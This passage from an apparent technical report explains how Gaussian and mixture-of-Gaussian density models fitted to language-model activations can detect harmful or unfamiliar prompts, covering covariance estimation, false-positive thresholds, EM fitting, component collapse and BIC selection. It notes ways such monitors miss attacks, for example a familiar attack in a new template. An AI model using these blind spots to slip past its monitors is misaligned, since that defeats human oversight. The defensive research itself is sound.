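*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) uses this distribution to detect faults in industrial processes. The distribution's mean is *d*(*n*² − 1)/(*n*(*n* − *d* − 2)), or about 104 here. Pires and Branco's constant, which is 98 here, is an upper limit on the squared distance of any fitting example, for any *n* and *d*. The mean squared distance of a new activation is therefore larger than the squared distance of any fitting example can be.

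The distances of the activations used to fit the Gaussian also have a known distribution. According to *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019), the scaled squared distance *t* = *nD*²/(*n* − 1)² follows a Beta distribution with parameters *d*/2 and (*n* − *d* − 1)/2. In this example, its 95th percentile corresponds to a squared distance of about 61. A detector with that threshold would flag about 96% of new ordinary activations instead of the intended 5%, and the chi-square cut-off of 67.5 would flag about 92%. The correct cut-off, from the *F* distribution, is about 160.

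A larger fitting set reduces this error slowly. For *d* = 4,096 and ten examples per dimension, the average new activation has a squared distance of about 4,551, which is above the chi-square cut-off of 4,246. Chen and colleagues fitted their single Gaussian to about 165,000 safe activations per model, or 40 per dimension for LLaMA3-8B. If those activations were exactly Gaussian, the chi-square cut-off would still flag about 31% of ordinary inputs. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their published results because they measured the false-positive rate on held-out data.

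The *F* distribution gives a correct threshold without held-out data if the activations are Gaussian and *n* exceeds *d*. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) gets an equivalent test by adding the new example to the fitting set, recomputing the mean and covariance, and comparing the example's distance with a Beta distribution. Both methods correct the false-positive rate, but neither improves the covariance estimate, so some anomalies still score below ordinary inputs because the estimate is noisy.

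### Shrinkage and diagonal covariance

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance *S* with a simpler matrix:

Σ = (1 − α)*S* + α (tr *S*/*d*) *I*

Here tr *S*/*d* is the average variance of the entries and α is between 0 and 1. Every direction that had zero variance now has α times the average variance, so the inverse exists.

Suppose 100 activations have 4,096 entries each, with an average variance of 1 per entry. The total variance of 4,096 lies in the 99 directions that the examples span, about 41 in each. With α = 0.1, these directions keep an average variance of about 37 and every other direction gets 0.1. A deviation of 1 then adds 10 to the squared distance in an unspanned direction and about 0.03 in a typical spanned one. The score therefore mostly measures an activation's distance from the span of the examples, which the pseudo-inverse leaves out. New ordinary activations also lie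 partly outside the span, so the developer still has to set the threshold on held-out data.

Ledoit and Wolf's method chooses α from the data, to minimise the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true covariance. Its estimate is

α = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ ‖(*x*ᵢ − μ)(*x*ᵢ − μ)ᵀ − *S*‖² / ‖*S* − (tr *S*/*d*) *I*‖²

capped at 1, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator estimates the sampling noise in *S*, and the denominator measures how far *S* lies from the simple matrix. If noise could explain the whole difference, α is 1 and the correlations disappear. This α is the best one for estimating the covariance matrix, which need not be the best one for inverting it or for detecting anomalies.

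A diagonal covariance keeps only the *d* variances, so two examples are enough to make it invertible, but it misses activations that are unusual only because they break a correlation between entries. With 100 examples, each variance has a standard error of about 14%. With that many examples, the chi-square cut-off would flag about 40% of new ordinary activations even if the 4,096 entries were independent and Gaussian.

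Talur and colleagues compared these estimators on four sets of dialogue requests, again with five examples of each kind. They averaged over 20 random choices of examples and fixed α at 0.1. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Examples in total | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
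| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The three repairs performed almost equally well, and each added more than 23 points on the smallest set. With ten examples per class on CLINC150, or 1,500 in total, the uncorrected covariance did as well as shrinkage. The repairs mostly made the distance perform about as well as other methods. The best competing score, computed from the classifier's outputs or gradients, was within about 1.5 points of shrinkage on every dataset, and results on the three smaller sets varied by about 3 points between runs.

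Shrinkage also barely changes the largest variances. If harmful inputs differ from ordinary ones mainly along directions where ordinary inputs vary a lot, the distance divides the difference by a large number, and the detector can miss it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage on 77 features, identifies this as a limit of shrinkage.

### Estimating the covariance from other data

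When there are several classes, the developer can give each its own mean and pool the deviations into one covariance:

Σ = (1/*N*) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (*x*ᵢ − μ_c)(*x*ᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

where *N* is the total number of examples. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the scarcity of examples per class as the reason for sharing the matrix. Each class uses up one direction for its mean, so the rank is at most *N* minus the number of classes. With 150 classes, 768 entries and ten examples per class, the limit is 1,350 and the matrix can be inverted. With five per class it is 600, and the matrix is singular.

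Pooling assumes that the classes have the same shape. Pooling equal numbers of the harmful and safe angles from *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, for example, would give a standard deviation about six times as large as the harmful group's own.

A developer with 20 transcripts of a new attack could also estimate only the mean from them and take the covariance from a large unlabelled set of ordinary activations. Talur and colleagues' experiment with 30,000 examples shows how much this can help. They note that a developer with five examples per class would not have those 30,000, but ordinary traffic is plentiful for a deployed language model. We think this is the most promising option for a developer with only 20 transcripts. It relies on attacks varying in the same directions as ordinary traffic, and 20 transcripts are too few to check that.

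Even the mean is hard to estimate accurately from few examples in high dimensions. Using the average of *m* examples as the mean adds *d*/*m* to the expected squared distance of a new example. With 20 attacks and *d* = 4,096, the expected squared distance rises from 4,096 to about 4,301, which is above the chi-square cut-off. A support test with that cut-off would reject about 72% of further attacks of the same kind, even if the covariance were known exactly.

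### Using fewer directions

Projection onto principal components keeps only the *k* directions with the most variance. With eigenvectors *v*ⱼ and variances λⱼ, the squared distance becomes

*D*ₖ² = Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (*v*ⱼᵀ(*x* − μ))² / λⱼ

In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) use this form to adapt pre-trained image models to new tasks. They argue that a new dataset leaves many of a general model's features unused, so the variance in some directions is close to zero and the full distance magnifies noise in those directions. They keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, or only 95% if the last component kept at 95% has more than 1% of the largest variance, because a slow decline suggests a long tail of noisy components. Averaged over groups of test sets, the reduced distance beat both the Euclidean and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

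The projection makes the detector miss anything outside the *k* components. This could hurt detection in language models, where an earlier study found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in entries that normally vary little. Components chosen from a handful of examples also appear to have more variance than they really do, so new activations score too low.

Projection onto a concept direction replaces the activation with one number, *z* = *w*ᵀ*x*, where *w* is a direction that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. A Gaussian for *z* has only a mean and a variance, which can be estimated reasonably well from 20 examples. Choosing *w* is the harder part. Pires and Branco prove that when *d* is at least *n* − 1, every arrangement of the points in a plane can be reproduced by some projection of the data. For a cancer dataset of 62 tissue samples and 2,000 genes, they drew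 an arrangement that separated tumours from normal tissue and then found a projection that matched it.

Suppose a developer has 20 examples with a concept and 20 without, in 4,096 dimensions, and both groups come from the same distribution, with equal variance in every direction. Chance alone puts the two averages about 20 standard deviations apart. If *w* points from one average to the other, it splits the fitting examples into two widely separated groups, but it does not separate new examples. The developer therefore has to use examples that were not used to choose *w* when fitting the Gaussians for *z* and judging the separation.

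A low-rank-plus-diagonal model describes a few strong directions of shared variation and gives each entry some variance of its own:

Σ = *WW*ᵀ + Ψ

where *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix and Ψ is diagonal. With *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 10 it has about 45,000 free parameters, compared with 8.4 million for the full matrix. Its inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹*W*(*I* + *W*ᵀΨ⁻¹*W*)⁻¹*W*ᵀΨ⁻¹

which requires inverting only a *k* × *k* matrix and the diagonal. Unlike projection, this model still penalises deviations outside the *k* directions. The developer has to choose *k*, for which the BIC's penalty on each parameter is one guide, and an entry whose variance comes out far too small can dominate the score. A mixture of such models is called a mixture of factor analysers.

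*Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) makes a similar assumption, that the data are a low-dimensional signal plus noise. It adjusts the eigenvalues of the sample covariance before inverting it, because the ordinary Mahalanobis distance may not be optimal when the dimension is large relative to the sample size.

### Thresholds from few held-out examples

A developer with 100 examples may not want to set any aside to choose the threshold. The developer can instead use cross-validation, either with the leave-one-out method described earlier or by splitting the examples into a few parts and leaving out each part in turn. The developer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the left-out scores, then refits the Gaussian to all 100 examples.

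The number of parts matters when *n* is not much larger than *d*. With *d* = 50 and five parts, each fit uses 80 examples, and the average squared distance on the part left out is about 143. The final fit uses 100, for which the average is 104. The threshold comes out near 235 when it should be 160, so the false-positive rate falls well below 1% and the detector misses anomalies that it could have caught. Leaving out one example at a time gives an average of about 105, almost the right scale. For an unshrunk Gaussian it needs no refitting, because each left-out distance follows from the fitting-set distance:

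*D*²(left out) = [*n*(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1)] · *t*/(1 − *t*), with *t* = *nD*²/(*n* − 1)²

In the same example, a fitting-set distance of 49.5 becomes 101, and one of 60 becomes 156. If another step uses the examples, such as choosing principal components or a concept direction, it has to be repeated within each fold of the cross-validation, and the formula no longer applies.

A few dozen scores cannot determine a 5% tail precisely, however the developer gets them. The table gives exact binomial calculations for independent held-out examples. The second and third columns apply when the developer uses the examples only to test a threshold that is already fixed, and the last column applies when the developer uses them to set the threshold by the conformal rule with a 5% target.

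| Held-out ordinary examples | False alarms in the test, and 95% interval for the true rate | Highest plausible rate if none is flagged (95% confidence) | Range containing the true rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 flagged: 0.1% to 24.9% | 13.9% | 0.1% to 16.8% |
| 50 | 2 flagged: 0.5% to 13.7% | 5.8% | 0.5% to 10.6% |
| 200 | 10 flagged: 2.4% to 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% to 8.4% |

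A detector that flags one in eight ordinary prompts could still raise no alarm in a test on 20 of them. The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 examples. These intervals are only approximate for cross-validated scores, which are not independent because they share most of their fitting data.

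Chen and colleagues prove a simpler guarantee for a threshold set on *m* held-out safe examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-positive rate is at most

*q* + √(log(2/δ) / (2*m*))

where *q* is the target. At 95% confidence and a 5% target, this gives 35% for 20 examples, 24% for 50 and 15% for 200. The bound holds for any score, but it is much looser than the binomial calculation because it covers every possible threshold at once.

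The same arithmetic applies to the harmful examples, which are usually scarcer. If a detector catches 12 of 20 harmful prompts, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 36% to 81%.

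## When does a mixture of Gaussians help, and how is it fitted?

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it fits data with several clusters poorly. Suppose one-dimensional activations form two equally large clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian fitted to all of them has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.04. Its density is 0.131 at 0, where there are almost no activations, but only 0.081 at 3, the centre of a cluster. A detector using this density would therefore rate an activation in the gap as more ordinary than a typical member of either cluster. A mixture of two Gaussians, one per cluster, has a density of about 0.00000001 at 0 and 0.40 at 3.

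The single Gaussian also fails to flag some points far outside the clusters. The point 5.5 is five cluster standard deviations from the nearer cluster's centre but only 1.8 overall standard deviations from the overall mean, so it would pass a test with a 5% cut-off.

When high-dimensional data form clusters, a single Gaussian may fit poorly in only a few directions. The covariance of the whole dataset is the average covariance within the clusters plus the covariance of their centres, and the centres of *K* clusters differ along at most *K* − 1 directions. If five clusters in 4,096 dimensions have the same covariance, a single Gaussian is too wide in at most four directions and correct in the rest. A mixture then helps only with anomalies that show up in those four. It can help much more if the clusters have different covariances, because a single Gaussian uses their average, which may fit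 none of them.

### Mixture density and responsibilities

A mixture of *K* Gaussians has the density

*p*(*x*) = Σₖ πₖ *N*(*x* | μₖ, Σₖ)

where *N* is the Gaussian density, and component *k* has mean μₖ, covariance Σₖ and weight πₖ. The weights are positive and sum to one. To draw an activation from the mixture, one picks a component with probability πₖ and then draws from its Gaussian.

The responsibility of component *k* for an activation follows from Bayes' theorem:

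*r*ₖ(*x*) = πₖ *N*(*x* | μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ *N*(*x* | μⱼ, Σⱼ)

In the two-cluster example, the right-hand component has a responsibility of 0.92 for the point 0.1, although the density at that point is only about 0.00000002. This is why Gong and colleagues paired responsibilities with a support test.

In high dimensions, responsibilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1. For example, suppose two clusters have 4,096 independent entries and their centres differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in each entry. The clusters overlap almost completely in any single entry, but the small differences add up, and a typical activation's log-density is about 82 nats higher under its own cluster than under the other. One component therefore dominates the sum, and the mixture's log-density is nearly equal to that component's log-density plus the log of its weight. Software has to work with these logs throughout,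 because the densities are too small for a computer to store.

If the components also share a covariance and have equal weights, the score is equivalent to the distance to the nearest centre. Lee and colleagues' image detector used the same distance with labelled classes as the groups, whereas a mixture's groups are estimated from the activations alone.

### Expectation–maximisation

No formula gives the best-fitting mixture directly. If a developer knew which component produced each activation, the means and covariances would be simple averages. If the developer knew the means and covariances, the responsibilities would follow from the formula above. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between the two calculations:

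1. Choose starting values for the weights, means and covariances.
2. Expectation step: compute the responsibility *r*ᵢₖ of every component *k* for every activation *x*ᵢ.
3. Maximisation step: let *n*ₖ = Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ, the effective number of activations in component *k*, and update
 - πₖ = *n*ₖ / *n*
 - μₖ = Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ *x*ᵢ / *n*ₖ
 - Σₖ = Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ (*x*ᵢ − μₖ)(*x*ᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ / *n*ₖ
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

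Suppose the fitting set is −3.5, −3, −2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the two components start with means −1 and 1, variance 4 and equal weights. The right-hand component's responsibility for the activation 3 is 0.82. Its new mean is the average of all six activations weighted by its responsibilities, which is 1.92. The next three iterations move the mean to 2.35, 2.87 and 3.00, and the variance falls to 0.17. The left-hand component changes symmetrically, so its mean reaches −3.00.

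The likelihood can't fall from one iteration to the next. For any positive numbers *q*ₖ that sum to one,

log *p*(*x*) ≥ Σₖ *q*ₖ log(πₖ *N*(*x* | μₖ, Σₖ) / *q*ₖ)

and the two sides are equal when the *q*ₖ are the responsibilities. The expectation step makes the two sides equal at the current parameters. The maximisation step then raises the right-hand side as far as possible, and the left-hand side has to rise at least as much.

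Expectation-maximization never lowers the likelihood from one iteration to the next, but it may not find the best solution. If both components of a two-component mixture start with the same mean and covariance, every responsibility equals the component's weight, so the two never separate. Less extreme starts can still lead to a poor local maximum, such as one where two components share one cluster while a third covers two others.

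The centres of a mixture are often initialised with *k*-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, compared it with two other initialisations for large mixtures fitted to language-model activations by gradient descent instead of EM. Training from *k*-means centres converged in 28,008 steps. Starting from randomly chosen activations took slightly fewer steps, 26,136, but reached a lower likelihood. Starting from centres drawn at random from a Gaussian took 38,880 steps and often gave poor solutions. However, *k*-means is itself slow to run on a very large dataset.

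Developers usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best result. They should compare the runs on held-out activations, because the run with the highest likelihood on the fitting set may have a collapsed component.

Fitting can also stop too early. Shafran and colleagues stopped when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between iterations. If a developer applied this limit to the average log-likelihood per activation in the six-point example, but started with a variance of 9 instead of 4, the second iteration would raise the average by only 0.0007. The run would end with means near −1.05 and 1.05, although more iterations would bring them to −3 and 3.

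### Covariance types

Most of a mixture's parameters are in its covariance matrices, and developers usually choose between four forms for these matrices. The counts below are of covariance parameters, for five components and activations with 4,096 entries. The means add 20,480 parameters in every case, and the weights add four.

| Type | Covariance of each component | Covariance parameters |
|---|---|---|
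| Full | Its own matrix | 41,953,280 |
| Tied | One matrix shared by all components | 8,390,656 |
| Diagonal | Its own variance for each entry | 20,480 |
| Spherical | A single variance for all entries | 5 |

A tied covariance lets the clusters differ in position but not in shape, and all the activations contribute to estimating it. A spherical covariance does not adjust for differences in scale between entries of the activation vector, so a few entries with large values can dominate the distances.

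With diagonal covariances, EM may cover a single cluster whose dimensions are strongly correlated with several components laid end to end. This can produce a good density estimate, but the number of components is then a poor estimate of the number of clusters.

### Component collapse and variance floors

The likelihood of a mixture has no upper limit. If one component's mean is exactly on a fitting example and its variance shrinks towards zero, the density at that example grows without limit, while the other components still give every other example a positive density. Each tenfold cut in the standard deviation adds 2.3 nats per dimension to the log-likelihood, or about 9,400 nats in 4,096 dimensions. This can't happen with a single Gaussian, because it has to cover all the other examples as well.

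The collapsed component is useless for detection because it gives an enormous density to one activation and almost none to activations nearby. It also no longer helps describe the cluster it started in.

A component with a full covariance can also collapse without shrinking onto a single point. In 4,096 dimensions, a component fitted to 4,096 or fewer activations has zero variance in at least one direction, which makes its density infinite. If each activation belonged to only one component, a fitting set of 165,000 activations, the size used in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, could therefore support at most 40 full-covariance components without collapse, and their covariance estimates would be very noisy.

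Repeated text can cause collapse even in a large dataset. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts that open with the same system message have identical activations throughout that message. If the mixture is fitted to every token, a component may collapse onto thousands of copies of one vector. Removing the shared opening before fitting avoids this.

A variance floor is a minimum value for every variance. After each maximisation step, the developer raises any smaller variance to the floor, or adds a small constant to the diagonal of every covariance matrix. For a full covariance, the floor has to apply to the eigenvalues, since a matrix can have large diagonal entries and still be nearly flat in some direction. The floor should depend on the scale of the data. The Python library scikit-learn adds 10⁻⁶ by default, which is far too little for activations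 with variances near 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a component that has collapsed onto one activation with that variance still gives it a log-density about 30,000 nats higher than that of a typical activation.

A higher floor makes the likelihood finite, but a mixture can still raise its likelihood by memorising single examples. If a component with variance 1 sits exactly on an example, the example's distance is 0 instead of about 4,096, which adds about 2,048 nats to its log-density. The component's small weight subtracts only a few nats. To limit this memorisation, developers can also reduce the dimension first, shrink each covariance, require a minimum effective number of activations per component, and check that the likelihood improves on held-out data.

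### Do activations have several modes?

The evidence for separate clusters comes mostly from plots and clustering algorithms. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) projected the hidden features of translation systems onto two principal components and saw several concentrations of points. They concluded that the Mahalanobis distance fails for text generators because it assumes a single mode. However, they did not compare a mixture with a single Gaussian, and a two-dimensional plot can't show how much the extra modes matter in the full space.

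Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, looked for clusters in LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. For each of four visual tasks, they divided 128 examples into five groups. In a two-dimensional map, the overall average fell in an empty region between the groups, much like the point 0 in the earlier example. However, they fixed the number of groups at five, and the algorithm would also have divided a single Gaussian cloud into five. They made the map with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together but can exaggerate gaps. The measured separation was also weak, as the spreads of neighbouring groups added up to about twice the distance between their centres.

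The results from steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, are better evidence. Adding a single average vector hardly improved the model's answers. Choosing the vector according to the nearest groups raised average accuracy on the four tasks from 50.9% to 68.0%. This suggests that an overall average summarizes these examples poorly, but the result would be similar if the right vector varied smoothly across one large cluster.

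*Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly found that the directions that moved individual activations towards one behaviour, a model's willingness to accept correction, fell into several clusters. However, the activations themselves need not cluster in the same way.

Other work found a single mode. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the hidden states entering a model's feed-forward layers as mostly unimodal and roughly Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers. In *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), the directions of averaged activations from human-written text clustered around one mean, as did those from machine-written text. Li and colleagues also found no significant benefit from a mixture in their test on ungrammatical sentences.

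These findings may be compatible with the evidence for clusters. In one dimension, two equal clusters with the same spread merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. So thousands of entries can each have a single peak even when the full vectors form clusters, as in the example with differences of 0.2 standard deviations. *Steer-to-Detect* measured how closely each activation aligned with the mean direction, and several clusters arranged evenly around that direction would also produce a single peak in that measurement.

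The most direct test is to fit one Gaussian and a mixture to the same activations and compare their log-densities on held-out data. A higher log-density for the mixture would not prove that the data have separate modes, because mixtures can also fit heavy tails and curved shapes. For a detector, the reason for the better fit matters less than whether the mixture gives anomalies lower log-densities.

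### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues fitted the largest mixtures described here. They used mixtures of factor analysers, in which each component has covariance *W*ₖ*W*ₖᵀ + Ψ, the sum of a low-rank matrix and a diagonal one. Each component had its own mean and ten directions of variation, the columns of *W*ₖ, but all components shared Ψ. The shared Ψ acts as a kind of variance floor, because no component can be narrower than Ψ in any direction, and shrinking Ψ would affect every component.

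They trained 12 mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture used 100 million token activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. With 32,000 components, each component gets an average of 3,125 activations, too few to invert a full covariance matrix in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The low-rank form avoids this problem and reduces the largest Llama mixture from about 270 billion parameters to about 1.4 billion.

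To check the fit, the researchers reconstructed held-out activations from the mixture. Using only the nearest *k*-means centre gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the directions of variation within each component captured real structure. Adding components reduced the error, with smaller gains beyond 8,000. The paper does not report how a single Gaussian performed, so these results don't show how much a mixture improves on one.

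The first application was localisation, finding the part of an activation that carries a piece of information. The researchers tested whether changing that part changed the model's answer as intended. Three tasks concerned the continent, country or language that the model associated with a named entity, and a fourth concerned the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For these tests, they trained smaller mixtures of 25 to 250 components on the benchmark's training data and reported the best of several settings.

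In all eight comparisons across Gemma and Llama, the mixtures beat sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. DAS, the strongest supervised method, beat the mixtures in six of the eight. The gap was largest on multiple-choice questions, where DAS scored about 92% on both models, while the mixtures scored 80.2% on Gemma and 70.5% on Llama.

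Part of the information was in the component means and part in the variation around them. On Gemma, using only the means barely changed the scores for continent, country and language, but it lowered the multiple-choice score from about 80% to 39%. Knowing which component an activation belongs to would not have been enough for that task.

The steering test moved activations part of the way towards a component's mean while the model continued the phrase "I think that". Another language model rated how well the text matched the component's description and how fluent it was. The mixtures' median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although the mixtures did worse at Llama's earlier layer. Larger mixtures brought no consistent benefit.

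Each method steered towards concepts from its own set of descriptions, so the targets differed. Scores also depended on the type of intervention. In a separate test on Gemma, moving towards the mean scored 0.24 on average, while adding the mean to the activation scored 0.12. Sparse autoencoders scored about 0.20 with their own best method. That is about 0.04 below the score for moving towards the mean, a much smaller gap than the difference in medians.

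None of these tests measured detection of harmful or unfamiliar inputs. Shafran and colleagues warn that the mixture may still assign an activation from a region missing from the training text to the nearest component, even if no component fits it. They expect such activations to have a high reconstruction error, which a detector could use alongside the density to check whether an activation lies in a region the training text covered.

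### What the components represent

Shafran and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture fitted to harmful prompts would not have exactly one component per kind of harm. Some of their components were broad and covered a theme such as film genres, while others were narrow and covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. Related components often lay close together, so a concept such as emotion was spread over several.

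The balance between broad and narrow components depended on the model and the number of components. The researchers sampled 50 components from each mixture and had a language model label them. Narrow components became more common as the mixtures grew, especially in Gemma, but most of Llama's were still broad in a mixture of 32,000. Three human annotators labeled a sample of 29 components and agreed perfectly with each other and with the language model. The mixtures were all fitted to single-token activations, and averages over whole prompts may group differently.

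Prompt format can also determine the clusters. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an unsupervised method grouped prompts from four simple tasks. Every cluster contained prompts from only one task, and many contained only one version of that task. In GPT-2, for instance, prompts that mentioned two people and prompts that mentioned three fell into separate clusters, although both tested the same skill.

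*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts by traces of the computation behind each answer, and the groups largely followed the prompt template. In GPT-2 Small, the groups differed in the order in which names appeared, and in Pythia-160M, they differed in finer details of wording. In Gemma, several groups included prompts with different name orders and different wording. A component fitted to one model may therefore have no counterpart in another.

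Some clusters reflect the method used to solve a problem, not just the wording. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) clustered eight models' solutions to mathematics problems, using summaries of activation size and gradients. Language-model judges found a shared method of solution in 77% to 82% of the clusters, compared with 6% to 11% of control groups drawn from other clusters. In seven of the eight models, asking for a different method of solving the same problem usually moved the solution to a different cluster, while rewording the problem usually did not.

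Their statistical test for the clusters is less convincing. Every clustering beat 200 random groupings of the same sizes, but *k*-means forms compact groups, so it would beat random groupings even on a single Gaussian cloud. The procedure also tried only 5 to 12 clusters, so it could not have found a single cluster.

A developer can apply the rewording test to a mixture fitted to harmful prompts by putting the same request into several formats, and different requests into the same format, to see which change moves the activation to another component. If changing the format does, the mixture may give a low density to a familiar attack in a new template, and a detector that flags high density under the harmful model would miss it.

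## How does BIC choose the number of components, and when does it choose badly?

The developer must choose the number of components, *K*, before fitting a mixture by expectation–maximisation. They can't choose it by comparing likelihoods, because a larger mixture always fits at least as well as a smaller one. A mixture of *K* + 1 Gaussians can reproduce any mixture of *K* by giving the extra component zero weight, and in practice it fits better, because the extra component fits some chance grouping in the fitting set. With one component per example the fit is perfect, but, as Ting (2026) points out in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, we learn nothing from it about the structure of the data.

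Developers therefore usually charge for each parameter. The most common charge is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 log *L̂* + *P* log *n*

where *L̂* is the maximised likelihood, *P* the number of free parameters and *n* the number of examples. The developer chooses the *K* with the lowest BIC.

### Where the penalty comes from

BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation in which *K* itself is unknown. If every *K* is equally probable beforehand, its probability given the data *X* is proportional to the marginal likelihood

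*p*(*X* | *K*) = ∫ *p*(*X* | θ, *K*) *p*(θ | *K*) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the parameter values θ that the prior allows. A larger mixture has a higher maximum likelihood, but its prior covers many more parameter values, most of which fit badly, so its average can be lower.

Gideon Schwarz published the large-sample approximation in 1978. It follows from the Laplace approximation in five steps:

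1. Near its maximum θ̂, replace the log of the integrand by a quadratic, log[*p*(*X* | θ̂) *p*(θ̂)] − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ*A*(θ − θ̂), where the matrix *A* measures how sharply the integrand peaks.
2. The integrand is now a Gaussian in θ, so the integral is *p*(*X* | θ̂) *p*(θ̂) (2π)^(*P*/2) |*A*|^(−1/2).
3. The log-likelihood is a sum over *n* examples, so *A* ≈ *nJ*, where *J* is the average curvature per example. Multiplying a *P* × *P* matrix by *n* multiplies its determinant by *n*^*P*, so log |*A*| = *P* log *n* + log |*J*|.
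4. Taking −2 times the log gives −2 log *p*(*X* | *K*) ≈ −2 log *L̂* + *P* log *n* − 2 log *p*(θ̂) − *P* log 2π + log |*J*|.
5. The last three terms stay bounded as *n* grows, so drop them.

The penalty reflects how much the data narrow down the parameters. With *n* examples, the data determine each parameter to within a width proportional to 1/√*n*. The share of the prior that fits the data well therefore shrinks by a factor of √*n* per parameter, which lowers the log of that share by ½ log *n*.

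The difference in BIC between two mixtures is about twice the log of the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. If the difference is 10, the mixture with the lower BIC has a marginal likelihood about e⁵, or 148, times that of the other. However, the terms dropped in step 5 grow with the number of parameters, so this approximation is reliable only when *n* is large compared with *P*.

### AIC and the integrated completed likelihood

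The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a different purpose, which is to estimate how well the fitted mixture predicts new data. The log-likelihood on the fitting set is too optimistic, by about one nat per parameter in large samples. Subtracting *P* and multiplying by −2 gives

AIC = −2 log *L̂* + 2*P*

BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are at least 8 data points, so it tends to choose fewer components. On data simulated from four Gaussians, Ting found that BIC was lowest with four components and AIC was lowest with five.

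The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) is for developers who want separate clusters as well as a good density. It adds a charge for activations that could belong to more than one component:

ICL = BIC − 2 Σᵢ Σₖ *r*ᵢₖ log *r*ᵢₖ

where *r*ᵢₖ is the responsibility of component *k* for activation *i*. The added term is zero when every activation clearly belongs to one component.

BIC and ICL can disagree however much data there is. For example, equal numbers of one-dimensional activations from two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 2 apart form a distribution with a single peak. Fitting two components instead of one raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.01 nats per activation. BIC chooses two components once there are about 1,100 activations. ICL adds a further penalty of 0.36 nats per activation for the overlap, which is larger than the gain, so it chooses one component at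 any sample size.

Overlap between components does no harm in a density detector, so BIC is a more relevant criterion than ICL. The choice between them seldom matters in the full activation space, where responsibilities are so close to 0 or 1 that ICL almost equals BIC.

### The selection procedure

1. Fix the layer, the pooling rule, any reduction in dimension, the covariance type and the variance floor.
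2. For each *K* from 1 to a chosen maximum, run expectation–maximisation from several starting points. Discard runs with a collapsed component and keep the one with the highest likelihood.
3. Count the free parameters. In *d* dimensions, *K* full-covariance components have *K*(1 + *d* + *d*(*d* + 1)/2) − 1, and *K* diagonal ones have *K*(1 + 2*d*) − 1.
4. Compute BIC for each *K* and take the lowest.
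5. If the lowest value is at the maximum *K*, extend the range. If BIC keeps falling, the minimum probably does not count clusters.
6. Set the detection threshold on examples that played no part in steps 2 to 4.

The developer can repeat steps 2 to 4 for each covariance type and choose the fit with the lowest BIC, because all the fits use the same vectors. But they cannot use BIC this way to choose the number of principal components. A density over 10 numbers has different units from a density over 50, so their likelihoods are not comparable.

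### The price of one more component

With *d* = 10 and *n* = 200, an additional full-covariance component brings one weight, 10 entries of the mean and 55 distinct entries of the covariance matrix, or 66 parameters. BIC rises by 66 × log 200, which is about 350, unless the fit improves. The log-likelihood therefore has to rise by 175 nats, or 0.87 per example. AIC requires 66 nats, or 0.33 per example. The other covariance types cost less:

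| Covariance type | Extra parameters | Gain needed under BIC (nats per example) | Gain needed under AIC (nats per example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 66 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Diagonal | 21 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Spherical | 12 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Tied | 11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

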